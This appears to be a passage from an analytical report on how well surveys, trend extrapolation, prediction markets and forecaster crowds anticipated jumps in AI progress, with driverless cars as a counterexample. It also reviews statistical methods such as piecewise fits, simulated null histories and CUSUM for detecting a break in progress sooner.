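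| First reasoning model, 2024 | Trend (reconstructed) | old ECI slope continues | 9 months late | 6–16 months |
| o3's FrontierMath score, 2024 | AI Digest survey | about 11% by the end of 2025 | 1 year late | under 1 month |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | 2022 tournament | gold in 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Manifold, days before | gold by 2025 | about 40% | close to zero |
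| Faster progress at Anthropic, from October 2025 | Trend | | | 6–13 months |
| Navier–Stokes problem solved, 2026 | Trend (reconstructed) | one Millennium problem in 26 years | about 1% | |
| Matrix exponent falls to 9/4, 2026 | Trend (reconstructed) | slow decline continues | 4 to nearly 1,000 years late | |

### Missing a break and adjusting late

The methods that did badly at predicting jumps in AI progress were not always slow to react to them.

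AI researchers did badly at both around the release of ChatGPT. But respondents to the 2016 survey were about right on how many tasks AI would master by 2023, so researchers have not always been too cautious.

Trend extrapolation worked well between jumps. Steinhardt's extrapolation, which assumed progress would slow, came within 1.4 points of the actual scores on both MATH and MMLU in 2023. At a jump, the size of the error depended heavily on the years and scale the analyst chose.

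Crowds of forecasters gave probabilities ranging from 30% for AlphaGo's first win to 2.3% for Olympiad gold, but they usually adjusted within weeks of a surprising score. They also do reasonably well on everyday questions. Metaculus and the AI Index ran a tournament from December 2018 to December 2019 with 100 questions and 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the crowd's average Brier score as 0.146, notably better than guessing, although many of the questions were still open then.

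A crowd can have a short lag simply by reacting to everything, which can also produce false alarms. After o3, the AI Digest respondents guessed about 10 points too high on FrontierMath. Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI about 20 years earlier after GPT-3, then moved it most of the way back. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and then earlier at least twice in 2026.

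The table also overstates how much faster the crowds were, because their short lags mostly come from single scores, while the long lags for trends come from slopes, which take longer to detect.

Traders on Manifold reacted to announcements almost immediately, but the probability they gave AI of winning Olympiad gold fell gradually for months while AI was improving. Nvidia's share price reflected ChatGPT fairly soon but fell after DeepSeek released R1, so a share price can move quickly and still be a poor guide to AI ability.

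### Why forecasters missed breaks or adjusted late

The long gaps between surveys account for much of the delay after AlexNet and ChatGPT, but not all of it, because the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved in the summer 2022 survey, even though PaLM was already out. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel repeatedly, and the panel's answers had also barely changed by mid-2026.

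Alexander suggests a cause that more frequent surveys would not fix. According to "Platt's Law", named for Charles Platt, people always predict that transformative AI is about 30 years away. Someone who has never worked through the problem picks a number of years that sounds reasonable, and the same number still sounds reasonable six years later. The researchers' answers from 2016 and 2022 partly fit this pattern.

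A shortage of data explains the trend errors on ImageNet, which had two earlier winning scores, and on MATH, which had one. It also explains why METR was reluctant to replace a six-year trend in early 2025. But it doesn't explain the errors on Go, where programs had been playing professionals for years, or on matrix multiplication, where the record goes back to 1969. Progress in those two fields had plateaued, so more data would only have made people more confident in the wrong forecast.

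New methods best explain the missed breaks. Deep networks won at ImageNet and Go, step-by-step reasoning and voting raised the MATH score, and reinforcement learning produced o1. None of these methods had affected the past scores that people were extrapolating, although deep networks had already won other contests. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, so it can't help if nearly everyone overlooks the same method. In their report on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues had given the benefits of averaging as one reason to expect researchers to forecast well.

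This explanation doesn't fit the MMLU forecasts for 2023. Hypermind's forecasters could see the new methods by then, but their forecasts were still far too low. It also doesn't fit the Olympiad market, because reasoning models had been public for ten months when the price was at 40%.

Caution about hard tests is another popular explanation, but it fits only some of the misses. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), language models' slow progress on ARC-AGI led many people to expect that meaningful progress would take years. MATH and the Olympiad also fit this pattern. But forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and expected a score on *Montezuma's Revenge* more than 30 times the actual record. The 2016 researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat the best *Angry Birds* players by about 2022. The 2022 group expected AI to do this before any other task, but it still had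 not done so when Alexander checked.

Levermore (2023) judged that AI had progressed faster in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics, than the 2016 respondents expected. So the researchers' bigger mistake was probably misjudging which tasks were hard.

Secrecy explains delays of several months. DeepMind kept Fan Hui's defeat secret for more than three of the five months in Metaculus' lag, and OpenAI published its pretraining losses about nine months after the bend. Secrecy can't explain errors of several years, because there is no sign that any company hid one of these results for that long. It is also irrelevant to AlexNet, which a university team entered in a public contest. Hidden results can also make a correct forecast look too early, because Levermore counted only public achievements.

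### Driverless cars

Someone who predicted a jump every year would have caught every event in the table, so a fair comparison has to include forecasts that were too early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes leading researchers as consistently underestimating progress in their own field. Driverless cars are a counterexample, and there are enough dated forecasts to compare with the driverless service running in 2026.

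By September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, offered driverless rides in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In some of the newest cities, people first had to join a waitlist. Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone on October 14 (*From the road*, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, although its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

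In August 2016 Ford planned to build self-driving cars for taxi services by 2021, according to *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* (Korosec, 2016). In March 2018 Waymo wrote in *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Waymo does not publish its fleet size, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, suggests a possible national total equivalent to about 130,000 trips a day. Even if that is right, it is 13% of the 2018 figure.

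Tesla's Elon Musk made some of the boldest forecasts. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports that in February 2018 he expected a coast-to-coast drive within six months "at the outside", and in November he expected full self-driving in 2019. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, using 30 cars with an employee in the front seat of each.

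That description comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has tracked such forecasts since 2018. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that industry executives made in 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. Brooks uses the list to show how strong the hype was, so it is not a fair sample of the industry. Honda, for example, said in 2017 that by 2020 it would sell a car that could drive itself in some conditions, with a person ready to take over. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* notes that Honda was only three months late.

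**Experts.** A 2014 University of Michigan survey mostly polled engineers and researchers in the car industry. More than half expected cars with fail-safe automated freeway driving to be on sale by 2020, according to University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014). Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* summarizes the forecast for cities as about ten years until highly automated cars and at least 15 until something like an automated taxi.

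These experts were more careful than the companies, but they seem to have been wrong to expect freeway driving before driverless taxis. By Brooks' account, Waymo had what looked like a full driverless taxi service in San Francisco by the end of 2024. A year later, it drove passengers on only a few stretches of freeway, and they had to sign up for it. The panel was therefore at least five years too early on freeways and perhaps five years too late on taxis. The taxi error is debatable, because Underwood's definition required a car that could go to most places.

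Brooks' own forecast may also have been too late. In January 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this eight years ahead of his date, but he does not fully count it, because remote staff can help the cars. His objection is reasonable, since during a power cut in December 2025 Waymo cars blocked intersections in San Francisco while they waited for people to confirm what to do at dead traffic lights. His forecast that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 looks safer, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities by the end of 2027.

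Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance on *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), which closed in March 2016. That was too high, but the Brier score of 0.12 reflects a smaller error than the executives' forecasts would have scored. Metaculus forecasters later gave 1% on *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021) and, on *Longbets series* (Barnett, 2020), 1% to driverless cars being commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024. Both forecasts were right, but they were made shortly before the deadlines, so they show little about when forecasters became less optimistic.

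The general public expected fully automatic driving later than the executives did. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* combines 15 surveys of 18,970 people between 2014 and 2019. The median answer was 2030. The share who expected it by 2020 fell from 15–22% in the 2014–2016 surveys to 3–5% in 2018. People who answered more than once were only slightly more likely to move their date later (39.4%) than earlier (35.3%).

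The industry took years to correct its forecasts for self-driving cars. In November 2019, weeks before the 2020 deadlines, Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* quoted Jaguar Land Rover's head of engineering as saying that everyone had expected the cars to be here by then. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that experts' forecast dates slipped by two to three years between 2021 and 2023, so the expected arrival was no closer. By 2025 the dates had slipped another one to two years, according to McKinsey's *Where to next?*, and experts expected large-scale robotaxis worldwide in 2030.

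This looks a lot like Platt's Law with a shorter time horizon. If people always say that something is seven years away, their predictions will be too late when progress is fast and too early when it is slow. This habit could produce both the missed jumps in AI and the false alarms about cars.

Cars also have to meet a much higher standard than a model taking a test. Minerva set a record on MATH with half its answers wrong, but a taxi service that failed on 1% of its trips would strand about 500 people a day in California. A taxi company also needs permits and a lot of money, and experts in McKinsey's 2025 survey ranked high costs as the biggest obstacle. The car forecasts are therefore better evidence about how people predict the use of a technology than about how they predict test scores.

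### What the comparison can't settle

People remember the ten events in the table largely because they were surprising, and any list chosen that way will make forecasters look too cautious. Suppose one forecaster gives every bold prediction a 90% chance and another gives each 10%. On the ten events alone, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81 (lower is better), so the first looks far more accurate. If we add the 18 executive forecasts that failed, the scores become 0.52 and 0.30, and the second looks more accurate.

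The best protection against hindsight is a set of questions written before the answers were known. The 69 resolved questions in Open Philanthropy's analysis of Metaculus come closest to this, and the crowd showed no clear bias on them overall.

The ten events may also provide only four or five independent tests of forecasting, because several relied on the same methods. The o1, o3 and Olympiad results all came from reasoning models within a year, and the same methods probably contributed to the results of 2026. AlexNet and AlphaGo both used deep convolutional networks. Similarly, the 18 failed car forecasts are closer to one test than 18, because the same difficulty delayed every company.

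The methods also differed in their questions and time horizons. The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance were forecasting three years ahead, while the Manifold traders who gave it 40% were forecasting days ahead and already knew about the silver-level result and o3. The survey questions were about folding laundry and writing essays, and investors were not answering a question about AI ability.

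Direct comparisons of the methods are rare. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, and Metaculus forecasters did better than Hypermind's on MATH and MMLU in July 2022. These six questions, all about test scores or mathematics, are too few to rank the methods.

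## How a new break could be detected sooner

Published trends took 6 to 16 months to reflect the arrival of reasoning models. Part of that delay shouldn't recur, because researchers have since built the measures they lacked in 2024. The rest comes from noise, since faster progress at first looks like an ordinary run of good releases.

### Testing for a break

The simplest account of progress is a single straight line through the record scores. The main rival is a pair of lines that meet at some date *T*:

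*score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)*

The score rises by *b* a year before *T* and by *b + c* a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tried 5,000 dates for *T* on its 17 record-setting models and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, which was in April 2024.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting *c* to zero gives the single line. Analysts therefore penalize extra parameters. The penalty for each is 2 points under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is 2.8 here, under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The second line adds two parameters, a change of slope and a date, so its total penalty is 4 points under AIC or 5.7 under BIC. It improved Epoch AI's fit by about 9 points. On the usual interpretation, the evidence favors two lines by 13.5 to 1 under AIC but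 only 5.7 to 1 under BIC.

These penalties don't fully allow for the search. Trying thousands of dates makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) account for this in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design machine-learning experiments. They tried every release date that left at least three models on each side. For each date, they calculated *F*, which compares the error that the second line removes with the error that remains. They then created 3,000 artificial histories with no break, using errors drawn at random from the single-line fit, and ran the same search on each.

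One of their measures is how little computing power a model needs to match a human expert's result. Its largest *F* was 26.5, which fewer than one in 1,000 artificial histories reached. The doubling time fell from 14 months to 3 in December 2025. Their other measure is the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing power used. Its largest *F* was 7.2, which 12% of the artificial histories reached. If they had picked the date in advance, an *F* of 7.2 from 17 models would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring by luck. The same models on the same tasks therefore showed a clear break in efficiency but no convincing one in quality, so a break in one measure doesn't necessarily mean a break in AI ability generally.

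Progress could also speed up smoothly. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves: a single line, two joined lines, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and recorded how far the curve's predictions missed the later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted every curve, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main test was the typical error over the next six months, a horizon chosen in advance. Epoch AI also reran the comparison with single observations left out, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these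 reruns.

This procedure, called expanding-window validation, is much closer to real forecasting than a comparison of fits. But the analysts chose the curves in 2026. The pair of separate lines won on three of the four measures, and hardly anyone would have proposed it in June 2024, when the public had never seen a reasoning model. The test shows which curve would have forecast well, which is easier than choosing that curve at the time.

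### Why a break looks clearer afterwards

Epoch AI's later figures show that the break was hard to detect at first. In September 2026 Epoch AI calculated a range that should contain the score of the next record-setting non-reasoning model 90% of the time. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the top of this range was about 137.7, and o1-mini scored 136.6, which was unusually high but within the range. The full o1, three months later, was the first to exceed the range, by about 3.5 points. The break would have been even harder to spot at the time than these figures suggest, because the range uses non-reasoning models released as late as February 2025, and an analyst in September 2024 had only five of them to work with.

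Ho and colleagues deliberately extended the trend from the worst moment, the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models came out. Their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low.

When the time since a break doubles, the new trend line is twice as long and has about twice as many releases on it, which together cut the error in its slope by a factor of about 2.8. Later data also establish when the break happened. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the break fell at the December 2025 release of GPT-5.2 only 48% of the time, and at GPT-5.4, released three months later, 20% of the time. When they left out the two newest models, the share of resamples with a significant break fell to 82%, the lowest in any of their checks.

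### How long noise can hide a break

Suppose the ECI has been rising by 8 points a year and the pace increases to 15. The gap between the old trend and the actual scores then grows by 7 points a year. If a typical release can land 4 points from the trend by chance, the gap could be due to chance for the first 4 ÷ 7 of a year, or about seven months. If the pace instead rose from 15 to 30 points a year, the gap would grow by 15 points a year and pass 4 points after about three months.

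Four points is realistic, since in June 2026 Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting reasoning model ran from 3 points below the trend to 5 above it. The range widens over time because the trend's slope is uncertain. If the pace had doubled on June 9, 2026, models exactly on the new trend line would have stayed within the range for about five months.

Irregular releases add to the delay, because analysts can't measure a model before it exists. Between September 2024 and June 2026, reasoning models set a new ECI record every 53 days on average, but the gaps ranged from 16 to 104 days. From a random day in that period, the average wait for the next record was about a month. A cautious analyst would also wait for a second record to confirm the break.

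| Change in yearly pace | Noise alone | Plus the wait for a record | Plus a second record to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 15 points | 7 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 15 to 30 points | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

By this estimate, someone who already had the index could have reported the April 2024 break sometime between December 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI published its analysis at least ten months later.

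The wait can be much longer. GPT-4's record run at the top of the index lasted almost a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). During such a run, the record scores can't be used to tell whether progress has slowed or a company is just slow to release its next model. Several releases close together can look like acceleration. For this reason, Epoch AI repeated its April 2026 analysis with daily values interpolated between the records.

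These problems are worse when a benchmark has run out of hard questions. Under the ECI's S-shaped formula, a small gain in ability raises the score about five times as much when a model is at 50% as when it is at 95%, and 13 times as much as at 98%. An error of one percentage point near the top of a test therefore becomes a large error in estimated ability. On new tests, where most models score close to zero, Ho and colleagues think the formula probably overestimates the test's difficulty.

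METR's time horizon has run into this limit too. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the test took 30 hours. A measure can thus fail when people most want to know whether progress has sped up. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) recommends testing for acceleration on benchmarks with at least five years of data and finely graded scores, but few benchmarks stay difficult for that long.

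### A simulated detector

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. They simulated a history of models and benchmarks in which ability rose at a steady rate that suddenly doubled, gave each model a random quarter of the tests, and calculated the index from the scores. The detector fitted two lines and reported an acceleration if the second was steep enough compared with the first.

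With moderate noise, the detection method detected the doubling within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became about four times as long when noise increased eightfold. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

Detection would probably be slower in practice than in the paper's example, which has 60 models a year scattered closely around one rising line, with typical errors worth about a month of progress. Epoch AI's range for actual record-setters implies errors closer to two months, and only about seven models a year set records.

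False alarms were the bigger problem. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If progress really doubled in one period out of five and the detector caught every doubling, only about 40% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

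The detector also missed the one real break it was tested on. It measured a 1.95-fold increase in pace in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2. A slightly lower threshold would have caught that break but also caused more false alarms.

### Early warning against false alarms

Factories have long used a simple rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice when a machine starts to drift. Applied to AI progress, it keeps a running total of how far new scores exceed the old trend:

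*new total = old total + points above the trend − 1*

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. Subtracting 1 each time stops small random errors from building up. In the invented example below, one new model comes out each month, and the pace increases from 8 to 15 points a year at the end of month 6.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
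| Points above old trend | 1 | −2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

An analyst who raises the alarm when the total exceeds 4 gets a false alarm in month 4 and a correct one in month 11, five months after the break. Raising the threshold to 8 avoids the false alarm but delays the correct one to month 13.

The higher threshold's extra two-month delay may seem small given how much it reduces false alarms. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the lower threshold produces a false alarm about once every three years, and the higher one about once every 28 years. In practice, false alarms will be more common than this, because a company's next model usually inherits whatever made the last one good, so several surprises in a row can have a single cause.

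CUSUM also can't distinguish a jump from a change of slope. A one-time gain of 4 points would set off the alarm at the lower threshold after two releases, even if the pace then returned to normal. The right threshold depends on what follows the alarm. A false alarm every few years does little harm if it only prompts an analyst to look more closely, but a company that would halt a training run needs stronger evidence.

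### The case that progress will flatten

All of these tests look for acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve about as well as an exponential one. An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential, rises fastest at its halfway point, called the inflection, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. METR had concluded that any inflection was far in the future, but the curve fitted in the paper reached its inflection in June 2025.

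They also propose a model to explain this, in which a system's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by the benefit of reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They prove that the product of several S-curves can keep rising steeply as long as a new one takes over whenever an old one flattens. Growth stops when the last one flattens. On this view, reasoning models sustained a trend that was flattening, and only another breakthrough of similar size would keep it going.

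The argument about breakthroughs is reasonable, but the fitted curves have predicted poorly. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of one and a half to two and a half hours for models released around June 2025, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the paper's date, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

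The two-part model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential curve until July. Globaïa reports that METR's measured time horizon had reached about 17 hours by April, well above both projections. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and present flattening as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

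A failed S-curve doesn't rule out the next one, because an analyst can always fit a new curve with a higher ceiling. An approaching ceiling would show up as a doubling time that keeps lengthening over several releases, because the growth rate on an S-curve falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling a model has reached. If the time horizon doubles every four months at the start, the doubling time will be 4.4 months at a tenth of the ceiling, 5.3 months at a quarter and 8 months at half.

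Evidence of a new break has to come from tests that still contain tasks much harder than what models can already do. Otherwise, models may keep improving after the test has hit its ceiling. METR already considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours less reliable. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above what human experts achieve, which should delay this problem. A pause in new records isn't enough to show a break. On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI's data had shown no new record for 84 days, but two of the earlier gaps were longer.

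The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a milder version of the argument, suggesting that companies were rapidly increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning until it caught up with pretraining. If so, the old pace should return once they finish, leaving the trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been. On an S-curve, growth would instead keep slowing. Both would first appear as a slowdown, and a fall from 15 points a year to 8 would take about as long to notice as the original rise.

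Another possibility is that models do better mainly because companies use more computing power on each task, which they can't increase forever. A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing how fast the cost and the time horizon double. If cost doubles faster, each further gain becomes more expensive relative to the human work it replaces.

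### Signals other than benchmark scores

**Training loss.** OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster about seven months before the Navier–Stokes proof. If OpenAI had published the loss monthly, outsiders might have had a few months' warning that something had changed, though not which problem would be solved. Loss data would not have helped them anticipate o1 or step-by-step prompting, since neither improvement came from pretraining.

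Results from unreleased models would have helped in more of the past cases, including AlphaGo and the 2025 Olympiad, where the companies had much better evidence than the public did. METR used such data in its assessment of Anthropic. METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic published, and Globaïa attributes most of the difference to newer unreleased models.

Internal results could also reveal a break before the next release, since a company can test a partly trained model every month, but they help forecasters only if people outside the company can see them.

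**Frequent small surveys.** Todd describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one of whom thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher. Nobody had thought this of Opus 4.6. The difference could be chance, because with one yes out of 18, the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 27%. Staff also estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each time, repeated surveys could still detect a change.

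More frequent surveys would have shortened the delay in detecting a break after AlexNet, but they probably would have helped less in 2022, when researchers' forecast dates barely moved despite PaLM. Questions about the next six months would be easier to check, and respondents would be less able to answer them from habit.

The price of renting AI chips could help detect a break sooner because it is public and changes quickly. It had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd notes that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. But rental prices rise whenever demand outgrows supply, so a popular coding tool can raise them just as a research breakthrough can.

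**Questions about methods.** Most forecasting questions are about what score a model will reach, and few are about the method it will use. Yet the important method was often visible months before the score. This was true of deep networks before AlexNet and AlphaGo, and of step-by-step prompting before Minerva's result on MATH.

A regular survey could ask researchers which new method is most likely to produce the next record, and how much that method would raise the record if it worked. Asking about the size of the gain matters because Hypermind's forecasters knew about step-by-step reasoning and still set their 2023 forecasts too low. No one has recorded how many equally promising methods failed, so the survey would need to run for a few years before anyone could judge how often it gives false alarms.

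The question's wording would also need testing. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute carefully defined the threefold acceleration they asked forecasters about, but METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants understood the question differently.
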